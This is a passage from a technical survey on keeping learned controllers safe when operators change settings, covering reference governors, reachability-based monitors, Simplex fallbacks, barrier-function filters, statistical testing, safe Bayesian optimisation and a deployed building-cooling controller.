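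None of these guarantees applies once an operator changes something the family holds fixed. In the one-state Youla loop, θ can take any value, but reducing the base controller's gain to 40 percent of its original value gives x⁺ = 1.1x whenever the observer predicts correctly. Q then has no prediction error to act on, so the state grows at every θ. When an operator overrides the controller's action, an observer that receives the actual action can keep tracking the plant until the controller resumes. If it receives the controller's unused command instead, the operator's intervention appears as a disturbance, and Q will react to it when control returns.

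## What can be checked while the system is running?

Runtime monitoring is easier than offline proof because a monitor only has to cover the plant's current state and the value the operator has just entered. Some monitors check a requested setting before it takes effect, using an earlier analysis of how the closed loop behaves at that setting. Others check every action the policy proposes, whatever the setting. These monitors can treat the policy as a black box, but they have to finish their calculation within each control period, often a few hundredths of a second.

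### Reference governors

The acceptance test V(x, θ_new) < ρ_new gives only a yes or a no, so after a refusal the operator has to wait or guess a smaller change. A reference governor calculates the largest change that is safe now. Ossareh, Shayne and Chevalier (2025), in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor*, describe it as an add-on to a loop that is already stable. If the loop is running with target v and the operator requests r, the governor replaces v with

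v + κ(r − v), where 0 ≤ κ ≤ 1.

κ = 1 grants the whole request and κ = 0 keeps the old target. To choose κ, the governor uses an invariant set O of pairs (x, v). If a pair is in O and the target stays at v, the loop respects its limits forever and the pair never leaves O. At each step, the governor takes the largest κ for which the new pair is in O. Once the loop has started in O, at least one choice always exists, because κ = 0 keeps the old target and O is invariant. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

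In the one-state loop with gain θ = 1 and the right holding action for each target, moving the target from 0 to 2 in one jump made the state diverge. Let O contain every state-target pair in which the state is at most 1 away from the target. The governor first sets v = 1, so κ = 0.5. The state moves to 0.26, which allows v = 1.26, and after four steps the governor applies the full target of 2. A larger O, with distances up to 1.9, would still lie inside the region of attraction and would allow a first move of 1.9. But the governor would then take 17 steps to apply the full target, because the state barely moves near the edge of that region.

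*Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) calls the largest possible O the maximal output admissible set. Even for a linear loop, an exact description requires infinitely many inequalities. Ossareh and colleagues avoid this by requiring the resting output to lie inside its limits by a small margin, so they need to check only a finite number of steps. For a nonlinear loop, their governor simulates those steps for each trial value of κ instead of storing O. It halves the interval of candidates after each trial, so ten trials locate κ to within a thousandth. The guarantee assumes an accurate model, an accurate measurement of the state, and a stable loop with a known resting output at every constant target.

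Ossareh and colleagues' test case is a simulated car fuel cell with three states. A sudden demand for current can starve the cell of oxygen, so the governor holds back the demand to keep the oxygen excess ratio at 1.9 or above. To allow for disturbances, they simulate many random disturbance sequences and apply the smallest κ that any of them requires. With 32 candidate values of κ, a consumer graphics processor could complete an update every 50 milliseconds with 512 sequences, or every 100 milliseconds with 1,024. The simulated run in which the limit held throughout used 8,192 sequences. A finite sample can't cover every disturbance, and they have not proved that κ = 0 always remains acceptable in this version.

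Other designs reduce the computation. Ayubirad and Ossareh (2025), in *A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints*, train a network to imitate a more elaborate governor, then adjust its output because training errors could otherwise let it break a limit. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) uses an explicit governor, which needs no search. Each target v has a level Γ(v), the largest value such that every state with V at or below it respects the limits. The applied target moves towards the request while V is below Γ(v) and stops when V reaches it. V then falls, and the target can move again. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) also moves the target by a formula, based on barrier functions, and uses only targets whose resting points satisfy the limits.

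The same rule works for gains and weights, with θ in place of v, if O covers pairs (x, θ). But the acceptable values of κ may then have gaps, as on the straight line between the two stable PID settings, so a bisection search could miss the largest acceptable value.

### Safe sets that depend on a setting

Some overrides change what the actuator can do. In the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.5u, where the actuator limits |u| to at most U, full corrective action brings the state closer to zero only if |x| < U. If an operator lowers U from 2 to 1 while x = 1.5, no controller can bring the state back to zero. A monitor therefore needs the safe set as a function of U.

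Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, compute such families of sets for nonlinear plants. As in the cruise-control example, they add each changeable parameter β to the state as a constant. Let l(x) be the distance from the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value function V(x, t; β) is the smallest distance that occurs between time t and a final time T if the controller always chooses the best action u and the disturbance d is always the worst possible. It satisfies

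min{∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d), l(x) − V} = 0,  V(x, T; β) = l(x; β).

During operation, the monitor evaluates V at the current β with one pass through a neural network. The controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set until T, even under the worst disturbance, where V is positive but not where it is negative. The parameter β may change the limits on u and d, or the unsafe set itself.

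In a simulated pursuit example, two vehicles travel at 0.75 metres per second, and coming within 0.25 metres counts as a collision. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 radians per second and the evader at up to 5. A fault then halves the evader's limit to 2.5, which enlarges the unsafe set so that the evader is now inside it. With a safety controller updated for the new limit, the evader starts avoiding the pursuer at once and is just outside the unsafe set when the fault clears, so it narrowly avoids a collision. With the unchanged controller, which still uses the limit of 5 radians per second, the evader keeps heading for its goal, starts avoiding the pursuer too late and collides.

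V was already negative, so the updated controller had no guarantee of escape and needed the fault to clear in time. A monitor can't prevent a fault, but it can hold an operator's request to lower the same limit until V is positive at the new value. The maximum over u shows only that some controller could stay safe. To get a guarantee for a fixed learned policy, an engineer has to replace that maximum with the policy's own action.

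The parameter can also describe the surroundings. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses it to measure confidence in a model that predicts how human drivers behave. When a driver does something unlikely under the model, confidence falls and the set of positions that the driver's car might reach grows. In one scenario, where a driver made an unexpected U-turn at a junction, the automated car detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would have without the confidence estimate, and stopped before the stop line.

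### From a learned value function to a proof

Traditional methods solve the equation for V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and is mostly impractical beyond six dimensions. Borquez and colleagues use DeepReach, which represents V with a neural network. Training took 75 minutes for the pursuit example, which has three states and one parameter. Their largest example has nine states and three parameters.

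Training reduces the error in the equation at sampled points (x, t, β). The error may be much larger between these points, and near the boundary even a small error can give V the wrong sign. The network may therefore label an unsafe state as safe. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that their sets have no formal guarantee.

Later work corrects such sets with probabilistic methods. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, instead prove a bound on the error. They use the solver dReal to show that the learned function differs from l(x) by at most ε₁ at time T, and that the error in the equation never exceeds ε₂ anywhere in the region of interest. If dReal finds a point that violates either bound, the program retrains the network around that point and tries again. Once both bounds hold, the learned value differs from the true one by at most

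ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Suppose ε₁ is 0.01, ε₂ is 0.04 and one second remains, so ε = 0.05. States with a learned value above 0.05 are then safe until T, those below −0.05 are unsafe, and those in between are undecided.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrate this on a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, with two states and a time horizon of one second. This is a much smaller problem than one with twelve inputs.

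### Switching to a fallback controller

A policy may still misbehave at a setting that has passed these checks. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified policy normally controls the plant, and a switch hands control to a simpler fallback controller before danger becomes unavoidable. For the plant above with U = 2, the fallback could be u = −2x, limited to ±2, which recovers from every state with |x| < 2. The switch accepts an action only if the next state is also in that range. At x = 1.5, it accepts an action of −1 because the next state is 1.75. If the policy chooses zero instead, the next state would be 2.25, so the fallback takes over. The guarantee holds for any policy at any setting, but it depends on the plant model, the switch and the fallback.

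In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) built such a switch for a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. Twenty times a second, their program computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach within the next second if the proposed steering and speed commands stayed constant. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the fallback takes over. The original controller regains control after its commands pass 30 checks, which takes 1.5 seconds.

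The program has 25 milliseconds for each check. It starts with coarse boxes and repeats the calculation with smaller time steps while time remains. On the car's own computer, checks took about 10 milliseconds on average, and fewer than 0.1 percent overran. In simulations on a laptop, nearly 3 percent overran.

Three steering controllers were tested in simulation: a neural network that steered from camera images, a controller that followed the centre line of the track, and one that steered towards the widest gap. The table shows how many of the 20 one-minute runs at each speed setting ended in a collision.

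| Speed setting | Network | Network with Simplex | Line follower | Line follower with Simplex | Gap follower | Gap follower with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.0 m/s | 19 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s | 20 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Simplex prevented all the line follower's collisions and most of the network's, though at the highest speed the network still collided in 7 of 20 runs. Musau and colleagues had not verified their fallback, a version of the gap follower that drives at most 0.3 metres per second and stops when an obstacle is within half a metre. They removed the remaining collisions by looking much further ahead, but the fallback then had to drive far more of the time.

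At 0.5 metres per second, the gap follower never collided without Simplex but collided in half the runs with it. Musau and colleagues write that the gap follower's collisions decreased, but by their figures the total rose from 6 to 10. The fallback's slow driving and sudden stops may have caused collisions by putting the car in the way of opponents, which drove at 0.5 metres per second. A monitor with an unverified fallback can evidently make a good controller worse.

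### Filters that adjust each action

Switching replaces the policy completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A barrier-function filter looks for the smallest correction. At each control step it solves

minimise ‖u − π(x, θ)‖² over u,
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) and the limits on u.

If the policy's action satisfies the constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged. When u enters the plant equations linearly and its limits are also linear, the problem the filter solves is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

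Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, put a filter of this kind around learned policies for a robot arm with 7 joints and a humanoid robot with 19. Their program chooses accelerations at every control step, subject to limits on joint angles, speeds and torques and on the distance between body parts. For a joint with speed q̇ and speed limit q̇_max, the barrier function is h = q̇_max − q̇, and the condition becomes

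q̈ ≤ λ(q̇_max − q̇).

With λ = 20 per second, a joint moving 0.1 radians per second below its speed limit may accelerate at no more than 2 radians per second squared.

On the real humanoid, a policy already trained to avoid violations still produced 10.04 per second. The filter reduced this to 0.80, and on the arm it eliminated violations. With the filter, the humanoid also operated for longer before a limit violation shut it down when operators commanded high walking speeds.

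Operators can change a limit without retraining the policy. Suppose a joint is moving at 2 radians per second and the operator lowers its speed limit from 2.5 to 1.5. With λ = 20, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 10 radians per second squared. If the motors can't deliver that, the program has no solution, the guarantee no longer applies, and safety depends on a fallback.

Model errors weaken the guarantee more gradually. If they cause unexpected accelerations of up to δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. For δ = 2 and λ = 20, that is 0.1 radians per second. Muraccioli and colleagues saw no violations in simulation, where the model was almost exact. They suspect that the violations on the humanoid came from a delay in estimating the forces when a foot hits the ground.

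To design a barrier function, an engineer has to work out in advance how early the system must start braking. A predictive safety filter works this out during operation, by planning. At each step it searches for a sequence of N actions that respects all the limits and ends in a set where a known fallback is safe. Among such plans, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. It applies that action and plans again. If it later finds no plan, it can carry out the rest of the previous one and then switch to the fallback. If the model is exact, the system therefore stays safe once the filter has found its first plan.

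In the plant with U = 2, the fallback u = −2x stays within the actuator's limit while |x| ≤ 1, so the filter's plan has to end in that range. Suppose x = 1.4 and the policy proposes no action. With N = 2, the smallest correction the filter can apply is −1.53. With N = 5 it is only −0.60, because the filter can postpone the strong correction. Longer plans interfere less with the policy but take more computation. For nonlinear plants, the search for a plan is generally non-convex, so a solver may not find one in time even if one exists. Muraccioli and colleagues say that earlier tests of predictive and barrier-function filters either ran only in simulation or left out physical limits such as joint ranges and collisions.

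### How a monitor fails

All these monitors predict the plant's behaviour with a model, which may be wrong or out of date. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) studies a controller that re-estimates its model as it runs. The governor can then no longer rely on keeping the previous target (κ = 0), because a target that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one.

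Changing a gain causes the same problem. Suppose the governor for the one-state loop lets the state lag up to 1 behind the target, which is safe at θ = 1. If the operator lowers the gain to 0.6, the loop recovers only from distances below 0.79, and a lag of 1 grows to 1.04 at the next step. Moving the target back by 0.3 would let the loop recover, but κ can only keep the target where it is or move it towards the request. Oveissi and Goel let their governor also search targets outside that range. If no target satisfies all the limits, the governor chooses one based mainly on how small the predicted violation is. The method worked in three simulated examples, the largest with 100 states, but they do not prove any guarantees.

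Engineers without a model can build a governor from recorded data, but they have to make other assumptions. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a data-driven governor from 2023 that has a proven relation to the model-based version but requires noise-free recordings.

A monitor can detect some model errors by comparing predictions with measurements. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* suggests turning the Lyapunov functions and invariants from a proof into runtime monitors for the control software. In the one-state loop, the proof for gains between 0.75 and 1 shows that x² falls by at least 13 percent per step. If measured x² falls by only 5 percent in a step, the model, the sensor or the software must be at fault, even if the state is still far from any limit.

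Sensor errors force a monitor to consider more possible states. Musau and colleagues measured how often the camera network was allowed to drive as they increased the uncertainty. With exact positions and model parameters, it drove 80 percent of the time. This fell to 38 percent with 45 percent uncertainty in the parameters, and to less than 2 percent when the car also had to estimate its own position. In that last case, the predicted boxes covered about 240 times as much area as they did without the parameter uncertainty. If an engineer underestimates the errors, the monitor may miss a collision, but allowing for all of them may result in a policy that hardly ever drives.

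Detection can also come too late. Musau and colleagues chose a one-second horizon because the car can stop in that time from speeds below 1.5 metres per second. Under constant braking, stopping time is proportional to speed, so at 3 metres per second the car would need about two seconds. If an operator raised the speed setting to 3 metres per second without lengthening the horizon, the monitor would detect a wall only after the car could no longer avoid hitting it.

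The fallback's safe region may also depend on the setting. In the plant with U = 2, the switch lets the policy move the state to 1.75. If an operator lowers U to 1.5 and nobody updates the switch, the switch still allows that move, although the fallback can no longer recover from there. The monitor therefore has to store the fallback's region as a function of the setting and use that region in the acceptance test.

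### Who decides when the monitor refuses an override?

Musau and colleagues repeat a common comparison between Simplex and a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. The comparison works well when the student is a learned policy, but it is less obvious who should be the instructor when a human operator enters the disputed command.

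One argument for the monitor is that operators often can't tell from a control panel which settings are safe. For example, the two-neuron policy is unsafe only at settings in the middle of its panel, which an operator would be unlikely to guess.

A mistake may also become irreversible before anyone can react. Lowering the gain from 2 to 1 made the one-state loop diverge from x = 3. Restoring the old gain after one step would have prevented this, but restoring it after two steps would not. A refusal usually causes only some delay or loss of performance, because the operator can repeat the request later.

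Operators can have good reason to object to a refusal, because it often means only that the monitor could not prove the requested setting safe. The setting may still work, as did the gains that failed only the stricter Lyapunov condition. Operators who get many unnecessary refusals are likely to look for ways to switch the monitor off.

The operator may also know something that the model leaves out. In another example by Borquez and colleagues, a pedestrian suddenly turns to avoid an obstacle missing from the robot's model, which had given the turn a low probability. An operator's strange-looking override may have an equally good reason, such as a leak, a person in the way or a failed sensor. In an emergency, refusing the override can itself cause the accident. And if the operator is responsible for the plant, taking away their means to act is hard to justify.

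Whether to defer to the operator or the monitor depends largely on whether the operator has information that the monitor lacks and whether waiting is safe. For most setting changes, waiting is safe and the effects are hard to foresee, so the case for deferring to the monitor is stronger. A governor also reduces the conflict by applying part of the requested change immediately. For direct actions in an emergency, the case for deferring to the operator is stronger, especially if the command takes the plant to a known safe state, such as a shutdown.

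The monitor can also treat requests proven unsafe differently from those it can't prove safe. With an error bound like Solanki and colleagues', it could refuse a request when the learned value is below −ε, and show a warning and ask for confirmation when the value is between −ε and ε. But even a proof that a request is unsafe depends on the model and the sensor readings. An operator who has reason to distrust them needs a way to disable the monitor, preferably one that takes a deliberate step and leaves a record.

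## What can testing establish where proof fails?

When a verifier returns "unknown", or nobody has a trustworthy model of the plant, engineers can still run the closed loop and observe the result. A planned series of trials can support a precise statistical claim. If engineers also assume smoothness, they can extend the results to untried settings.

### How many random trials are enough?

Suppose an engineer draws a setting θ and a starting state x₀ at random, runs the loop for a fixed time, and records a failure if it breaks a limit. Let p be the unknown probability that a trial fails. If the engineer runs N independent trials, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ.

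If p is greater than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore chooses N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β for some small β. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 the right-hand side is 687.3, so the engineer needs 688 trials. If they all succeed, the engineer can claim with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at most 1 percent. This confidence means that if p were above 1 percent, fewer than one in a thousand such test series would finish without a failure.

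The formula does not include the number of states or settings, so a quadrotor with twelve states and ten settings needs the same 688 trials as the one-state loop. Testing for rarer failures takes more trials, with N rising to 69,075 for ε = 0.0001. N grows more slowly as the required confidence increases, and reducing β to one in a million only doubles it.

The claim can also survive a few failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use a version for k failures in N trials,

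Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. With k = 0 this is the earlier condition. With one failure, the same claim needs 920 trials instead of 688. The engineer has to fix N in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the inequality holds will pass too often by luck.

One test of this approach used three simulated cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables. A neural network had labelled a set of starting states as safe. Of 3,684,118 random starts from that set, 731 ended in failure, so with 90 percent confidence at least 99.979 percent of the set is safe. An earlier method accepted only sets without any observed failure. In one comparison, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 percent made the certified set about 45 percent larger.

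### What random trials can miss

The probability p depends on how the engineer draws the trials. For example, the two-neuron policy turns a panel setting s into a gain θ for the loop x⁺ = 1.5x − θ tanh x. Starting from x = 1, the policy fails in a band that covers 23 percent of the settings. A test of 20 random settings would miss that band entirely only about once in 200 attempts.

Three neurons are enough to make a much narrower band:

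θ = min(1.5, 0.4 + 500|s − 0.5|).

The gain is now 1.5 almost everywhere and drops sharply around the middle of the panel. The unsafe band covers about a thousandth of the range, so there is nearly a 50 percent chance that all 688 trials succeed. The resulting claim is still correct, because p is about 0.1 percent. But people tend to choose round numbers, and an operator who sets the panel to exactly 0.5 gets an unstable loop every time.

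If operators choose each part of the range at most c times as often as the tests did, the failure probability in use is at most cε. With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 10 percent. If an operator always picks one exact value, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound also applies only to the average over settings and starting states. A failure probability of 1 percent could mean that every setting fails from 1 percent of the starting states, or that 1 percent of the settings fail from every starting state. If a dial has 20 fixed positions, the engineer can test each one separately. Keeping the overall confidence at 99.9 percent requires 986 trials per position, or 19,720 in total. Even then, the controller could still fail from up to 1 percent of the starting states at each position, whereas a setting in the safe region has no failures from any starting state.

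Trials also have a finite length, so they can miss later failures. Some of the policies that Barbara and colleagues trained looked stable for 100 seconds and then diverged. Niloy and colleagues had a million successful runs. If the starts were independent draws, those runs would bound the failure probability at about 7 in a million, but only for the one reported path of θ.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, argue that simulation alone cannot guarantee safety. They divide the network's inputs into cells and use a formal verifier to list every action the network might choose in each cell. They then assume the worst listed action and calculate, without sampling, an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from that cell. The method produced useful bounds for aircraft collision-avoidance networks,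 but it requires a plant model that gives the probability of each outcome. If the operator setting were another input, each small range of settings would get its own bound, so averaging could not hide a narrow range of unsafe settings.

### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

The scenario approach uses random samples to choose a setting as well as to check it. Suppose an engineer wants the lowest gain at which the one-state loop converges from |x| ≤ 1. The engineer draws 688 starting states uniformly and chooses the lowest gain that works for all of them. Convergence from x requires a gain above x/(2 tanh x), so the starting state furthest from zero determines the gain. Its distance from zero is typically about 0.9985, which gives a gain of 0.6561.

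The exact limit is 0.6565, so the chosen gain is slightly too low. A gain chosen this way will always be too low unless a sample lies exactly at the edge. Still, the engineer can claim with 99.9 percent confidence that this gain fails from at most 1 percent of the starting states.

For d settings, the standard theorem uses the inequality above with k = d − 1, so choosing two settings takes 920 samples. It also assumes that the choice is a convex problem, which requires the settings that work for each sample to form a convex set. Learned policies often break this assumption because a band of unsafe settings leaves a gap in that set. In that case, the engineer can choose the settings by any method and test that choice on 688 new samples.

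Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to make a claim about the next one. Suppose an engineer records how close each of 99 runs came to a limit. If the next run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of staying at least as far from the limit as the fifth-closest recorded run. This probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded.

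Conformal prediction assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the future one, would not change their joint probability. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) satisfies this assumption by checking a neural controller on independently generated trajectories. The assumption fails if an operator picks the next setting after watching the last run, or if the plant wears out. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, a widely used version of the method, reduces to a scenario problem, and that both approaches give the same inequality for their safety question.

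### Searching for failures

Falsification uses optimisation to search for a failure, choosing each trial based on earlier results rather than at random. Let J(θ, x₀) be the smallest distance to a limit during a run, counted as negative if the loop crosses the limit. An optimiser searches for the setting θ and starting state x₀ that make J as small as possible.

With a differentiable simulator, the search for a violation can use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers J and moves back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. *D4+* (2025) notes that such gradients are often unavailable, so other optimisers are needed. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) combines a learned substitute for the system with optimal control, which calculates the best sequence of inputs. A violation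 found on a substitute still needs to be confirmed on the system itself.

A search that finds no failure does not prove there is none, because the optimiser may never get near it. With the original two-neuron panel, the gain falls steadily towards the middle from both ends, so following the gradient leads to the unsafe band. With the three-neuron panel, the gain is constant over more than 99 percent of the range, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient-based search that starts there does not move.

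One testing tool can miss violations that another finds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that a tool called FREAK needed very few simulations on most benchmarks but found no violation in two where another tool, DTFAL, found one.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of networks designed so that gradient searches miss their errors. They trained 26 classifiers to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and to resist attack everywhere else, then discarded any planted error that a stronger search could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Failures in ordinary controllers may be easier to find, but the benchmark proves that a network can pass a standard search and still be wrong.

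SoundnessBench was built to test verifiers, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three tools that are supposed to give mathematical proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a new version, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Earlier, in a 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every case in one benchmark, and the organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver. An engineer who has a computer-generated proof for a range of settings therefore still has a reason to search that range for failures.

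### Widening a safe region on the real plant

Random trials and falsification both run the loop at settings that may be unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real plant. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from a setting that engineers already know is safe and moves outwards as measurements come in. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports its first use on a real robot.

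Let J(θ) now be the performance measured in one experiment and J_min the lowest acceptable value. After each experiment, a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) for every setting. The algorithm may try a setting only if

μ(θ) − 2σ(θ) ≥ J_min.

σ is small near tested settings and large far from them, so the rule excludes distant settings until the algorithm has tested settings closer to them. The algorithm considers the permitted settings that might be the best so far or might show that further settings are safe, and tries the one whose performance is most uncertain.

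The robot was a small commercial quadrotor with two adjustable gains, one for its position error and one for its speed. Each experiment measured a one-metre change of position over five seconds. The 10,000 candidate settings deliberately included some that would certainly cause a crash. Starting from gains that were stable but performed poorly, the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller in 30 experiments, and performance never fell below J_min. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with an unstable setting.

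In this experiment, J_min was used as a proxy for stability, because unstable loops usually perform badly. But a controller with high gains can track well on average and still exceed an input limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore models each safety limit separately from performance. It also adds conditions such as flying speed as inputs to its models, so experiments at one speed inform the choice of gains at another.

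SafeOpt can reach only settings connected to its starting point by other safe settings. In Ho and colleagues' example, a PID loop is stable for two separate ranges of kI, so a cautious search that starts in one range would not normally find the other.

### The smoothness assumption

The confidence rule depends on how quickly performance can change with the setting. The engineer enters this as a length-scale, which was 0.05 for both gains of the quadrotor. In the model used there, the correlation between two settings r length-scales apart is

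ρ = (1 + √3·r)e^(−√3·r).

Suppose the model's initial prediction is J_min everywhere, and a noise-free measurement is one initial standard deviation higher. The rule then permits a new setting if ρ ≥ 2√(1 − ρ²), which holds up to r ≈ 0.32, so the algorithm may change one gain by up to about 0.016. Doubling the assumed length-scale doubles the permitted step, whether or not the real plant is that smooth.

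Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) explain in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* why the guarantee usually fails in practice. The theory replaces the factor 2 with a number calculated from a bound on the size and roughness of J (its norm in a certain space of functions). They know of no way to derive that bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations used a constant such as 2 instead, which loses the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function sometimes left the supposed confidence region.

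Their alternative, LoSBO, needs a limit L on how steeply J can change and a limit E on the measurement error. If a test at θ₁ gave the value y, another setting θ is safe whenever

y − E − L‖θ − θ₁‖ ≥ J_min.

With y one unit above J_min, E = 0.1 and L = 5, the safe distance is 0.18. If both limits are correct, this is a proof. The engineer may get L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, but a value that is too low makes the conclusion unsafe.

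Knowing L also solves the problem of the narrow band. On the three-neuron panel, about 300 evenly spaced tests from x = 1 would certify the whole range except for a small part around the middle. Random testing misses the failure there almost half the time, even with 688 tests. The advantage of even spacing disappears as settings are added, because testing every combination of 300 values for each of five settings would require over two trillion tests.

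Most safe optimisation methods rely on measurement noise being equally strong at every setting and rarely extreme. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) relax these assumptions in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. They use the scenario approach to bound the noise from samples, and tune a controller for a simulated robot arm.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers on hardware. The great majority adjusted fewer than ten parameters, and 57 used basic Bayesian optimization without extensions such as safety constraints. The review confirms that most practical applications of SafeOpt still set the confidence factor to a constant, usually 2 or 3. It also cites a 2019 study in which safety violations occurred because the statistical model had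 the wrong parameters. Stenger and colleagues nevertheless consider constant confidence factors useful for cautious behaviour.

### Testing compared with formal proof

| Method | Model needed | Number of settings | What a successful result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | None, if tests on the plant are safe | Any | Failures are rare among trials drawn the same way |
| Falsification | Usually a simulator | Many, but with more places to miss a failure | A failure exists, if the search finds one |
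| Safe Bayesian optimisation | No plant equations, but a smoothness limit | Usually fewer than ten | Tried settings are safe with high probability, if the smoothness limit is right |
| Formal proof | Plant equations and network weights | A few, in small systems | Every setting and start in the range is safe, for that model |

Testing has less of an advantage than the first column suggests. Engineers rarely want to run hundreds of random trials on hardware, so they use a simulator, and the result depends on a model just as a proof does. Hardware tests don't depend on a model, but they cover only the conditions on the day of the test.

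For a small loop with one or two settings, a formal proof is therefore usually worth attempting first, with falsification to catch software mistakes. With ten settings, random trials may be the only practical source of a numerical guarantee, and the engineer has to accept that this guarantee is an average. Sometimes a proof isn't available even for two settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues were working with two gains, but they had no model of the quadrotor's proprietary on-board controller or its time delays, so they had no equations to give a verifier.

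## How are override ranges set in deployed systems?

Companies that run learned controllers on real plants rarely have a full set of equations to give a verifier. In the best-documented cases, engineers chose the limits by judgement, simulation and supervised trials, and kept an older controller ready to take over. None of the published accounts includes a proof that covers a range of settings.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

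*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account. DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-management systems, tested a learned controller called BCOOLER on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose set-points for conventional controllers to follow. In one plant, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F and the condenser pumps' flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute.

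The facility managers' settings were values in a list of constraints, with 59 on the program's actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. The engineers compiled this list from experience and from long discussions with Trane and the managers, who had never had to state their limits so precisely.

The action constraints always hold, because the program discards every action that violates one. A constraint on a measurement is harder to guarantee because it depends on what the plant does next. Ten neural networks predict, for example, the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The program accepts an action only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions stays within the limit. With a limit of 45°F and an average of 44.6°F, it accepts the action if the standard deviation is 0.3°F but rejects it at 0.5°F. If the prediction errors followed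 a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the ten predictions, an action that only just passed this test would still break the limit about one time in six. In one experiment, BCOOLER met these constraints about as often as Trane's rule-based controller, which also broke some of them.

Limits that were reasonable on their own sometimes conflicted. For example, if one rule requires a chiller set-point of at least 46°F and another caps it at 2°F above a value that the manager has set to 43°F, no set-point satisfies both. The engineers discovered such conflicts when the program found no permitted action, and worked out with Trane how to fix them. They also relaxed some limits after noticing that the rule-based controller was taking useful actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. A control panel could catch some conflicts earlier by checking that at least one action would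 still be permitted before it accepts a manager's new value.

The effect of a limit also depends on sensor calibration. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the pipe. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the pipe's, the same set-point would make the water 2°F too warm until BCOOLER adapted.

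Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. DeepMind's team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. The engineers chose this minimum dwell time to prevent frequent cycling and did not derive it from a Lyapunov function.

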